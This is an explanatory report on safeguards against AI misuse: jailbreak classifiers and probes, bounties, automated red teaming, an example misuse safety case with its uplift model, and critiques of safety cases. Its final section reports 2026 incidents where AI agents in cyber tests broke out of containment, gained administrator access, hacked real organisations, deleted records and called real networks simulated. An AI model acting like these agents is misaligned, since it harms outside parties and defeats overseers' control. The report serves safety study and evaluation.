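The improvement in security is less certain because red teamers found so few jailbreaks. If the final system were no better than the paired classifiers, 198,000 attempts should have produced about 3.7 serious jailbreaks, and red teamers would have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The team also changed the questions and bounty payments between some tests. The two-stage system did well in its bounty too, but experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort.

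A refusal rate of 0.05%, or one request in 2,000, would hardly bother most users, and some of those requests presumably deserved refusal. An average can hide a group that fares much worse, though, as it did with SMIRK's construction worker, and here that group is probably working biologists and chemists. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, and the 2025 classifiers caused more extra refusals on chemistry questions than on general traffic.

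### Why the probe and the classifier complement each other

Cunningham and colleagues also compared monitors on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red teaming, with each monitor set to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of ordinary chats. The probe alone let through about 1.4% of the attacks, nearly matching the classifier built from Haiku. Averaging the probe's score with that classifier's worked better than either alone, and clearly better than combining two separate classifiers, which takes more compute to run.

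The team's explanation is that the probe and the classifier make more independent errors than two separate classifiers do. When it ranked the attacks by each monitor's harmfulness score, the rankings of the probe and the Haiku classifier agreed less than those of the two separate classifiers. The explanation is plausible because two separate classifiers both start from the text, while the probe uses the calculations of the model writing the reply. An attack that makes the text look harmless may still leave traces in those calculations.

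Even with a lower correlation, the probe and the classifiers are far from independent, because they learned from the same kind of synthetic data, based on the same constitution. If the constitution omits a dangerous topic, both are likely to miss it, a common-cause failure. The team also chose the weights for each pair on the same exchanges it used to score them, which inflates the results. The effect is probably small for the probe paired with the Haiku classifier, since equal weights worked almost as well.

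### The argument for releasing Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's main safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, required stronger protections (AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3) once a model could significantly help people with a basic science background to obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic first applied these protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, with classifiers that initially covered only biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had not established that the model needed ASL-3 protections but could not rule out that it did.

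The safeguards report argues that the protections meet the policy's standard of being "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. Anthropic interprets this standard as requiring significant obstacles to the most likely routes to harm, not protection against every attack. The report sets no numerical limit on the risk because nobody has the real-world statistics needed to calculate one.

The argument assumes that an attacker would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. A jailbreak that works for a few days would then be of limited use, provided that Anthropic finds and fixes it. The protections therefore work on different timescales:

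- Classifiers block harmful replies as the model writes them.
- Slower, more powerful classifiers review conversations afterwards, looking for jailbreaks that got through.
- A bug bounty pays outsiders to report universal jailbreaks, at first between $1,500 and $26,000 each.
- Contractors search public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen login keys.
- Engineers retrain the classifiers when they learn of a new jailbreak.

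Vetted users with a legitimate need can get access without the blocking classifiers, so the argument also depends on how well Anthropic vets them.

Retraining classifiers quickly supports the fourth claim of a safety case, that the system stays safe in service. To test this approach, Anthropic divided about 16,000 red-teaming prompts by date, generated many variations on the earlier half and trained a classifier on them. The success rate of the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it one to two hours, though deploying it could take days. The retrained classifier also blocked more harmless questions, with false alarms on a set of advanced biology questions rising from 17.9% to 21.5%.

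Anthropic concluded that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most 10% to 20% of days. This estimate depends heavily on how quickly Anthropic fixes each jailbreak. If a new public jailbreak appeared every 30 days and each took three days to fix, one would be available 10% of the time, which is within the estimate. If each took ten days to fix, one would be available a third of the time.

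The main argument does not cover some threats. Anthropic considers it unlikely that an attacker would privately find a universal jailbreak well before bounty hunters do, or buy one on a black market. It is less confident about attackers who need only a little help. Such an attacker might get a complete plan in one session and carry it out without further advice, so a fix a few days later would come too late.

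### How the argument fared in 2026

In its Risk Report of February 2026, Anthropic said it knew of no publicly available universal jailbreak since the protections began. This supports the original estimate, although Anthropic acknowledged that its contractors might not have got into the places where people trade jailbreaks. More than 100 bounty hunters were active each month, and the top payment had risen to $45,000. Two other parts of the argument had weakened. Anthropic had taken longer than it hoped to fix privately reported jailbreaks, and it had given less priority to reviewing conversations afterwards because the results were not useful enough to act on. It rated its models' contribution to catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons as very low but not negligible.

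Anthropic also overlooked a large gap in the classifiers' coverage. From May 2025 to April 2026, they did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). About 50,000 people with access produced about 133 million exchanges. A single software setting had switched off both the blocking and the logging of flagged conversations, which hid the gap from Anthropic.

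Anthropic later used a model to search the transcripts, and staff read 62 flagged conversations that did not come from its own teams or from deliberate red teaming. They found no clear misuse. In August, Anthropic revised its February rating from very low to low and said the discovery made other unknown gaps more likely. Red teaming the classifiers would not have exposed this gap, because the classifiers were not running.

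Anthropic also investigates misuse after it happens. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company's investigators disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including some biological misuse. The team used what it learned to strengthen the safeguards.

More capable models have also changed the balance between safety and usefulness. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately blocked almost all biology questions. Blocked questions go to Claude Opus 5, which has weaker biological skills. Because users still get an answer, a wide safety margin is easier to tolerate than it would be if the questions were refused. This fallback is safe only if the weaker model can't provide dangerous help itself.

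In August, Anthropic rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), this reduced the number of biology questions sent to the weaker model by about 85%. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development.

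Participants in a public bug bounty for Fable 5 made about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. They found no universal jailbreak, but they did find two jailbreaks that worked only on particular tasks, SC Media reported from the model's system card, the document in which a developer publishes its safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released in September, describes the same biology safeguards and a wider safety margin for cybersecurity, because the new model is better at hacking. Fable 5.1's safeguards cause fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch but more than those of Opus 5. Anthropic had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak.

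Such results depend partly on what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have broken Fable 5's safeguards shortly after its release, and that Anthropic denied this was a real jailbreak. Anthropic has since drafted a scale for grading how severe jailbreaks are. A shared scale would make these disputes easier to settle, particularly if someone other than the developer applied it.

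OpenAI also uses two stages to monitor biology conversations, as Cunningham and colleagues describe. A fast classifier checks only whether the content relates to biology, and a second classifier, which needs more compute, examines whatever does. Anthropic's first stage looks for signs of a jailbreak attempt. OpenAI's first stage should be harder to fool, because a topic is probably easier to recognise than an intention. But it also sends all harmless biology content, such as students' homework, to the second stage, which increases the total compute needed.

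### Attackers who adapt

Fixed tests can overstate the strength of these safeguards, as they did for image classifiers, because real attackers change their methods when the old ones fail. This casts doubt on several of the best figures for language models. For example, the fall from 11% to 0.53% after retraining was measured on attacks by the same group of red teamers in the same programme, and a new group with other ideas might break through much more often.

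The human participants in Sharma and colleagues' bounty could adapt their attacks because they knew how the system worked, learned which of their answers had passed and could try again. They therefore received more help than a real attacker would. But a bounty shows only what its participants can find with the time and tools they have.

In October 2026 Anthropic reported testing an automated red-teaming system against three generations of its biology classifiers. For each of eight questions on each classifier, it compared the system's best attack with the best human bounty submission. The system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other. The system needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months.

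This is strong evidence that a well-equipped attacker could achieve more than the bounties had suggested. The classifiers may still have worked in part, since an attack can beat the best human submission and still produce an incomplete answer. Anthropic's developers also know their own classifiers better than an outsider would. Still, the earlier estimate that a universal jailbreak takes a skilled person at least 33 hours is of little use for judging an attacker who can leave a program running over a weekend.

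Anthropic replies that it can use the automated system to find weaknesses before attackers do, retrain its classifiers on them and repeat the process, so it does not rely on any classifier remaining unbeaten. It expects training against one kind of attack to help against others, but says it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers".

The reply is reasonable for a project that requires months of advice, because an attacker would have to find a new jailbreak after every repair. But it depends on Anthropic making those repairs quickly, and the company said in February 2026 that they were taking longer than it had hoped. A regulator assessing this argument would learn more from the dates when Anthropic discovered and fixed each jailbreak than from another test score.

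## An example safety case for misuse safeguards, and its critics

Anthropic's argument for releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 set no numerical limit on the risk of misuse. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), published the same month, showed how a developer could set one. The team included researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models.

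The paper's example uses a hypothetical developer and AI assistant. A red team might report that a jailbreak took 30 hours to find, but the developer can't tell from that figure alone whether the model is safe to release. That also depends on how many people would try to misuse it, how long they would keep trying and how much damage they could do. Clymer and colleagues combine these into an estimate of expected harm per year, which the developer compares with a threshold.

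Tests have shown that the assistant, without safeguards, could give real help with some kind of large-scale harm. The developer therefore has to argue that the safeguards reduce the risk enough, rather than that the model is too weak to be dangerous. The paper considers only novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. It counts a misuse attempt only if the novice works on it for more than two weeks.

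### How the claims support one another

In simplified form, the argument looks like this:

- **C0:** The assistant does not increase one class of risk by more than a threshold, T.
  - **C1:** It could do so only by helping novices along one particular route to harm.
  - **C2:** While the safeguards and the developer's policies are in force, the added risk from that route stays below T.
    - **C2.1:** The developer corrects the problem within one month of finding that the risk is rising towards T.
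    - **C2.2:** The tests give a cautious upper limit on the risk over the coming month.
    - **C2.3:** That upper limit is below T.
  - **C3:** The safeguards stay in place and keep working.

C2.3 compares two numbers, and the comparison means little unless the tests are as conservative as C2.2 requires. The tests cover only the next month, so the argument also needs C2.1, which states that the developer can fix a problem within a month. Together these claims support C2. But C2 covers only one route to harm and assumes working safeguards, so C0 also depends on C1 and C3.

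Most of the detail is under C2.2. The test requests must represent what novices would ask, and the tested safeguards must be no stronger than those in service. Red teamers must be well equipped, well motivated and, on average, more skilled than novices. The assistant must behave the same way in tests as in use. Every figure used to calculate harm must err on the side of caution.

The only evidence for several of these claims is "expert assessment". C1, for example, depends on experts' reading of the assistant's capability tests. If the experts overlook a second route to harm, the rest of the argument doesn't cover it.

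C3 is also weakly supported. The paper's evidence is that the developer has promised to keep the safeguards, and that no outsider seems likely to be both able and motivated to remove them. This evidence doesn't cover accidents, such as the software setting that switched off Anthropic's classifiers for its contractors.

### Measuring the effort

Like Anthropic, the hypothetical developer relies on trained refusals, classifiers, a jailbreak bounty and retraining, which it does every day. It also checks users' identities and bans those who repeatedly make suspicious requests. If the black-market price of a jailbreak falls to what a novice might pay, the developer buys the jailbreak first.

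To test these safeguards, threat experts write a set of harmful requests that covers the route to harm. The engineers who build the safeguards don't see the requests, so they can't tune the safeguards to them. Red teamers then try to get answers, in any order and with any wording. Each answer receives a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means it is as helpful as the unguarded assistant's answer. Each red teamer's results form a curve of requests answered against time spent, and the developer combines and extends these curves.

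Bans need a separate test, because red teamers who kept losing their accounts would have little time left to look for jailbreaks. In the main test they keep their accounts, but the developer tells them when it would have banned them and adds a penalty to their time. A second red team measures how long it takes to get around the identity checks, and experts adjust the result for illegal methods that the red team can't use.

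Daily retraining causes a different problem. In deployment, retraining might remove a jailbreak after a novice had used it for a day, but a red teamer could use the same jailbreak on every request in the set in an afternoon. The test therefore also triggers retraining whenever a red teamer has obtained three answers. Clymer and colleagues call this cautious because their experts judge that a novice can't benefit from more than three answers a day. If a novice could use ten, the test would make the safeguards look stronger than they are.

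The developer also has to make sure red teamers do their best. Contractors own no shares in the company and receive a bonus for raising the estimated risk. The developer drops contractors who do much worse than the others, and pays bounty hunters only for results.

Red teamers are allowed to use anything a novice could obtain, including other AI models. This matters more now that Anthropic's automated system has outperformed human bounty hunters. Once novices can get similar tools, a red team without them will no longer be a conservative stand-in for novice attackers.

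### From effort to expected harm

The next step is an "uplift model", which estimates how much the assistant adds to a risk that already exists. The expected harm per year is

**R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt**

Here *a* is the expected number of attempts per year and *D* is the expected damage from a successful attempt. The function *f(t)* describes how long novices persist before they stop, and *p(t)* is the chance that an attempt lasting time *t* succeeds. The integral averages that chance over everyone who tries.

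The developer calculates *R* for a world without the assistant and again for a world with the guarded assistant. The difference is the uplift:

**U = R(guarded assistant) − R(no assistant)**

Threat experts estimate the chance of success without the assistant, and use the capability tests to estimate it for the unguarded assistant. The red team's results then supply the chance for the guarded one:

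**p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)**

*Q* is the number of requests a novice would make per month to the unguarded assistant, so *r/Q* is the time needed for *r* requests. *E(r)* is the extra time needed to get *r* requests past the safeguards. According to this equation, safeguards delay novices but don't otherwise change what they can achieve.

The paper leaves the values of these inputs to the developer's experts, so the figures in this example are invented. Suppose ten novices try each year, a success causes $100 million of damage, and T is $20 million a year. A novice would make 30 requests a month to the unguarded assistant. Red teamers need 20 days of jailbreaking to get 30 answers. They would have lost two accounts in that time, and replacing each one takes five days, so *E(30)* is 20 + 2 × 5 = 30 days. If the delay stays proportional to the number of requests, each month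 of progress takes two months with the safeguards in place.

| Novices per year | Give up after | Chance of success, no assistant | Unguarded assistant | Guarded assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 months | 0.5% | 3% | 1% |
| 3 | 4 months | 1% | 8% | 3% |
| 1 | 12 months | 5% | 25% | 12% |

A novice who spends four months with the guarded assistant makes as much progress as they would in two months with the unguarded one, and so has a 3% chance of success.

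Without the assistant, the expected number of successes per year is 6 × 0.5% + 3 × 1% + 1 × 5% = 0.11, or $11 million of damage. With the guarded assistant it is 0.27, or $27 million. The uplift is $16 million, which is below the threshold, so the developer may release the assistant. Without safeguards, the expected damage would be $67 million and the uplift $56 million.

Suppose one of the six novices in the first row persists for a year instead of two months. Expected damage rises to $15.5 million without the assistant and $38 million with the guarded one. The uplift is $22.5 million, 41% higher than before and above the threshold. The developer can no longer release the assistant, even though the safeguards and the red team's results are the same.

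The uplift is also proportional to the number of attempts and the damage from each success. If experts disagree by a factor of ten about either, their estimates of the uplift will differ by the same factor. More red teaming won't settle such a disagreement, because it measures only the delay.

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that they use a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and advise caution wherever the conclusion depends on its details. They argue that an uncertain model is generally more useful than none. Developers can at least use it to see which guess the decision depends on, which in this example is how persistent one person will be. The model is least necessary when the red team's results are extreme. If getting past the safeguards clearly takes more time than the assistant's help would save, a novice would do better without the assistant, and the uplift is close to zero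 whatever the other inputs are.

The paper lists six assumptions behind the calculation and says that some are false, though a developer can compensate by choosing cautious figures. One assumption is that the number of attempts per year is fixed. An assistant known to help with weapons might attract people who would not otherwise have tried, so a cautious developer would have to increase *a*. Another is that attempts are independent, although novices can share a jailbreak. But being cautious about every input can raise the estimate so much that it triggers constant false alarms. Clymer and colleagues warn that such tests would be "crying wolf" and would burden companies needlessly.

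Besides safeguards, preparation by hospitals, software companies and governments could reduce the risk from misuse by making attacks less likely to succeed or less damaging when they do. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the example safety case as one possible approach and mentions such preparation as another.

### Keeping the estimate up to date

The estimate can become wrong soon after release, because far more people can then look for jailbreaks. The developer therefore releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below the threshold T, and keeps testing the safeguards for as long as the assistant is in service. If the estimate approaches T, the developer strengthens the safeguards or restricts access within a month.

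After release, red teamers may spend months on their search, and they also look for jailbreaks on social media and black markets. When somebody reports a new one, the red team tries it. If it works, *E(r)* falls and the estimated risk rises. In the example above, a jailbreak that reduced the delay to almost nothing would raise the uplift from $16 million towards $56 million.

Account bans affect the estimate only through the time it takes to replace an account. The developer has to measure that time again if it changes its identity checks or somebody finds a quicker way round them. The number of banned users could also be a useful warning sign, though the paper doesn't use it as one. A sudden rise might mean that more people are attempting misuse, which would contradict the assumption that the number of attempts is fixed.

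This argument includes response time for the same reason Anthropic's does. The developer claims only that it can repair the safeguards before a novice has time to exploit a failure, so the claim depends as much on how quickly it can repair them as on how strong they are.

Clymer and colleagues test it with a simulation in which novices begin their attempts at random times and a universal jailbreak appears. From then on, the assistant behaves as though it had no safeguards. A novice who is partway through an attempt keeps their progress and continues at the faster, unguarded rate. The risk rises gradually, since even these novices need more time to finish. With the paper's example settings, the risk takes three months to pass the threshold, so a response within one month is fast enough.

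The month in C2.1 begins when the developer identifies the problem, which leaves about two months to discover it. Other settings could leave much less time. Suppose the uplift in the worked example climbs steadily from $16 million to $56 million over a year. It would pass $20 million after about 36 days, so the developer would have to discover the jailbreak within six days to have a month left for the repair.

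A month may also be too short for the repair itself. Waymo's last software update came eight weeks after the first known school-bus violation. An AI developer can restrict access to its model at once, but doing so also cuts off legitimate users. Clymer and colleagues recommend practising the response before release.

The argument fails for harms that a novice could cause within a few days of finding a jailbreak. It also becomes much weaker if a handful of answers is enough to cause the harm. The paper leaves such fast threats as an open problem, and Anthropic's argument had the same gap.

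### Evidence or advocacy

The example is part of a larger effort to apply safety cases to the most capable AI models. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, argue that safety cases could be useful for both company decisions and government regulation. *Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases*, which collects the views of several researchers, summarises the argument that safety cases are more flexible than fixed rules and place responsibility on the developer, who knows the system best. However, rules are cheaper to follow and easier to enforce, and there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work.

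In Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, Ryan Greenblatt objects that writing a safety case requires researchers to argue that a model is safe. Greenblatt expects this to distort their judgement, especially at a company that would carry on even if it couldn't make a good case. Such a company has an incentive to make the document as flattering as possible.

Greenblatt would prefer companies to publish risk reports. A risk report collects the strongest evidence for and against danger, including incidents, broken commitments, employees' views and questions the evidence can't settle. It doesn't have to state how large the risk is. Outside experts without a financial interest would review the report and anything the company removed before publication.

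Greenblatt also considers the obvious reply that developers should carry the burden of proof, because AI companies control much of the evidence and can avoid looking for bad news. If the public expects a safety case and a company can't produce one, the natural conclusion is that the company should stop, whereas a lack of evidence may look like permission to go ahead if the public expects only a report of known risks.

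Greenblatt agrees that the burden should be on developers, but predicts that they would write bad safety cases and that pointing out the flaws would not be enough to make anyone act. One compromise in the post is to put a safety case inside the risk report, where others can criticise it. A reader commenting under the post doubts that calling the document a risk report would make its writers much more candid.

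Anthropic's experience partly supports both sides. In its Risk Report, the company admitted that its repairs were slow, which is the kind of unfavourable evidence Greenblatt wants published. But a safety case like the one Clymer and colleagues describe would also have made the slow repairs hard to ignore, because repair time is one of its claims.

In *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases*, Greenblatt considers much more powerful systems that can outperform top human experts. Greenblatt estimates a less than 20% chance that companies could make a strong safety case for such systems if they build them within four years. A strong case would show that the company's total risk of causing an existential catastrophe is very low, perhaps under 0.25%. Greenblatt also expects that no company will pause on its own because it lacks a safety case, since a pause of many years would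 leave it unable to compete.

Any safety test can be judged partly by whether a bad result would change what the company does. Greenblatt worries that researchers are building tests that could support a safety case but would not stop a release. The example safety case meets this standard in writing, because its policies require the developer to withhold the assistant or restrict access when the estimate is too high. But the paper doesn't describe a regulator who could force the developer to follow those policies, as the British offshore regime has.

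Joshua Clymer, the lead author of the example, agrees with part of this criticism. In comments for *Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases*, Clymer prefers risk reports in the near term, because safety cases take more work and are harder to win political support for. Clymer expects safety cases to be useful mainly because they clarify thinking. For instance, trying to write one draws attention to failures too rare to appear in tests but common enough to occur among millions of users. Clymer thinks companies can already make a good safety case covering misuse by novices, but that it will be at least five years before they can make one that gives high assurance against extinction-level threats from vastly superhuman AI.

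### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire in flight over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the official inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". It had taken nearly four years and cost over £400,000, according to *Normalisation of Deviance* in the *London Review of Books*.

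The safety case for the Nimrod missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft. Haddon-Cave (2017) told nuclear engineers in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that leaking fuel had caught fire on an exposed hot pipe. The people who prepared the safety case had widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They treated the work as paperwork rather than a search for hazards, and an independent adviser did not prevent this.

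This is close to what Greenblatt fears, but the inquiry also found that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes this finding. The engineers on Wilkinson's offshore platform did this kind of careful work when they found the pipes without shutdown valves.

The "safe anyway" argument is even weaker for AI misuse than it was for the Nimrod, because large-scale attacks are rare. With the invented figures in the worked example, an assistant with no safeguards would still have about a 49% chance of going a year without a successful attack. A developer could easily have a clean record for a year or two and learn almost nothing about whether its safeguards worked.

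### Hazards before and during development

Feakins and colleagues share the concern about paperwork, which they call "paper safety", but conclude, unlike Greenblatt, that the fault lies in how AI researchers have adapted safety cases. In their view, most frontier safety cases justify a release after the developer has finished the model. An aircraft engine, by contrast, is safe because its engineers reduced the hazards at every stage of development, and passing the final tests is only part of the evidence for its safety.

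Safety engineers start by identifying hazards. They remove those they can, reduce the risk from the others, and record what remains and who has accepted it. They keep the record, called a hazard log, until the system goes out of service. Feakins and colleagues find little of this work in frontier safety cases. Their own sketch covers two hazards, deceptive behaviour by the model and help with weapons of mass destruction, and gives each a set of controls for development, release and after release.

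The criticism applies to part of the misuse example. Clymer and colleagues start with a model that already has dangerous knowledge and examine whether the safeguards can contain it. A safety engineer would first ask why the model needs that knowledge. The researchers mention filtering the training data and making a finished model "unlearn" dangerous material. They doubt that filtering would work, since much of the knowledge also has legitimate uses, and note that other researchers have circumvented current unlearning methods. These may be good reasons, but they appear in an appendix and are not part of the safety case.

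The fixed threshold also departs from British practice, which requires operators to make risks as low as reasonably practicable. A developer with an uplift of $16 million and a threshold of $20 million could stop reducing the risk. Under the British principle, it would still have to adopt a cheap measure that reduced the uplift to $10 million.

The criticism is less fair to what happens after release, because continued red teaming and the one-month response are central to the example. Clymer and colleagues also describe a safety case as an ongoing process rather than a single certification. Some developers are also starting before release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, says companies should have to prepare structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning.

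Reusable templates for AI safety cases, which appeared in January 2026, are another response. A template can save developers from inventing an argument structure for every model, and it makes it easier for reviewers to spot missing claims or evidence. But it won't cover a hazard its designers didn't think of, and filling one in could easily become a paperwork exercise, as the Nimrod's safety case did. Feakins and colleagues also oppose turning safety arguments into fixed standards, because safety cases are supposed to adapt to each system and setting.

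### Capable agents

Feakins and colleagues believe that many safety engineering methods can carry over to frontier AI, though they expect formal proofs to be difficult for such complex models. Long (2026), who comes from the same research community at York, is more doubtful. In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long argues that engineers who try to apply these methods to highly capable AI immediately run into unsolved scientific problems in agent foundations, the theory of what agents are and how they pursue goals.

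As Long explains, engineers begin a safety case by drawing a boundary between what they are responsible for and the environment. They then state the system's operational design domain, meaning the conditions it is designed to operate in, and usually consider only its intended use. These steps are straightforward for a braking system but much harder for an agent that can write its own software, rent computers and persuade people to help it. Such an agent can change both its own reach and its surroundings while it works, so a list of operating conditions may be out of date before it finishes its task.

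The misuse example differs from the usual safety case because it deals only with unintended use. It otherwise avoids most of these difficulties by considering an assistant that only answers questions and claiming only that safeguards will slow novices down. But it still has to show that the assistant behaves the same way in deployment as it did in tests. Clymer and colleagues argue that the models of 2025 did not appear able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety tests, but a developer would have to defend that judgement again for each new model.

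The example safety case also dismisses the danger of rare misbehaviour by the assistant, partly because the assistant cannot cause large-scale harm on its own. A developer could not make this argument about an agent with the skills and access to do serious damage unaided, and would need a safety case that treats the model as a possible attacker.

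## AI agents inside frontier laboratories in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests. The models were working as agents, which carry out long tasks on their own by running programs and acting on the results. Nobody had jailbroken them. Both companies had removed or reduced the usual safeguards against hacking so that the tests could measure the models' hacking skill. Everyone else's safety therefore depended on one operating condition, that the models could not reach the internet.

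That condition was false from the start at Anthropic, while at OpenAI the models made it false during the test. The two failures would have required different monitors.

### Exercises with an open connection

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the first three cases on 30 July. In a longer assessment, Anthropic added a fourth, which dated from January. All four happened in exercises built by the same outside partner. Each exercise gave Claude a fictional scenario and a target machine, and asked it to retrieve a secret text. The instructions didn't specify which systems Claude was allowed to attack. They stated that Claude had no internet access, but an error in the set-up had left the connection open.

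| Model | What it did | How it interpreted its surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in the main public library of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. | Repeatedly described them as simulated, despite considerable evidence that they were real |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like the fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
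| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated organisations' accounts | Took the internet for a complete replica, then realised its mistake and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into other organisations' systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in the same depth |

In July, Anthropic blamed mainly operational errors, because Claude kept calling the internet a simulation, but later concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. Its researchers reran the Mythos 5 transcript from several points with altered evidence. Clearer signs of a real network made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that saw each result without the preceding work were much more likely to recognise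 a real system. The internal model may have stopped partly by luck, since it carried on attacking in most of the reruns.

An agent is therefore a poor monitor of its own operating conditions. A separate monitor would have had a much easier task, because it would only have needed to see the network traffic. Any successful connection to a public address shows that the condition is false, regardless of the model's reasoning or goals. Similarly, the conditions monitor in the runway study checked the aircraft's position without interpreting the image. A network monitor must inspect the traffic itself, however, because a check of the settings could repeat the error that left the connection open. Testing before each exercise that a program could not reach a public website could also have exposed the fault.

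Anthropic later ran a check of this kind, scanning about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts, just under 2% of the total. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed the January incident, which Anthropic discovered only in August. The seven runs behind the four incidents each involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, so even an alarm an hour late could have cut them short. Anthropic has also given METR, an independent evaluation group, access to transcripts and staff for METR's own investigation.

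Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a case that the AI Security Institute reported on 4 August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. A connection alarm would not have helped, because the institute had given the model internet access on purpose. A monitor would have needed a definition of which systems the model was allowed to touch, which Anthropic's exercises had not provided either.

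### How OpenAI's test environment failed

Models in an internal OpenAI cybersecurity test got past the controls meant to isolate them. A technical report from OpenAI describes how they broke into parts of the company's research systems in July 2026. They also broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, although nobody had told them to target it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) identifies two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and one that OpenAI used only internally, and reports that the agents gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure.

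A connection test before the exercise might have passed, because the models had not yet broken out. The monitor would have had to watch the boundary throughout, including any internal services the exercise shared with the rest of the company. It would also have had to run where the agents couldn't alter it, since someone with administrator rights can often switch off a monitor on the same system. This illustrates Long's objection that a capable agent can change its own operating conditions.

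OpenAI already monitored only some of its agents. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had focused this monitoring on models in internal use and on its main reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest work. The warning signs that Axios reports could have served as safety performance indicators if OpenAI had set thresholds at which testing had to stop.

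After the breach, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then restored the work case by case. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release and put its largest planned run on hold. By then it had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in its safety policy.

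OpenAI's new monitoring works in stages, like Anthropic's misuse classifiers. Detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims for the system to send an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An agent could therefore continue for about an hour before being paused. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute needed to run the models it covers.

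### A safety case tested in September

On 20 September, an OpenAI research model that was still in training contacted an outside chatbot from an environment that should have had no internet access. It was trying to identify the author of a blog post. The incident is a useful test of the safety case OpenAI had written for the work. *What Would It Take to Restart?* (Zinner, 2026) quotes two of the safety case's assumptions from OpenAI's incident report: that the model could not reach the live internet, and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded.

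The first assumption was false. The second was partly true, because the monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. A search of the logs later found other connections that the monitor had rated as less serious than they were. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it continued, and staff were unsure whether to stop it. Someone stopped it manually about two and a half hours after the alert.

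Neither assumption covers what happens after an alarm, although Zinner notes that the full internal document may. This kind of monitoring protects people only if the response to an alarm works. In the Cruise collision, the car detected the impact and then dragged the pedestrian.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It also decided not to resume training the model involved, even though the training reward had already penalised the behaviour. Similarly, the AI Clinician continued to recommend many hazardous doses after its developers added a penalty for them.

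In its guidelines on safety documents for training, published on 28 September, OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that AI safety cases are difficult to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. The main requirements appear in a Chinese-language summary by 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*:

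- The safety case covers alignment training (teaching the model to behave as its developers intend), containment and monitoring.
- Another member of the team writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the argument, and the training team has to reply.
- Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.
- Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.
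- If someone finds a weakness that could invalidate the safety case, a prepared plan pauses every affected run.
- The company keeps records of the agents' work in a form that nobody can alter.

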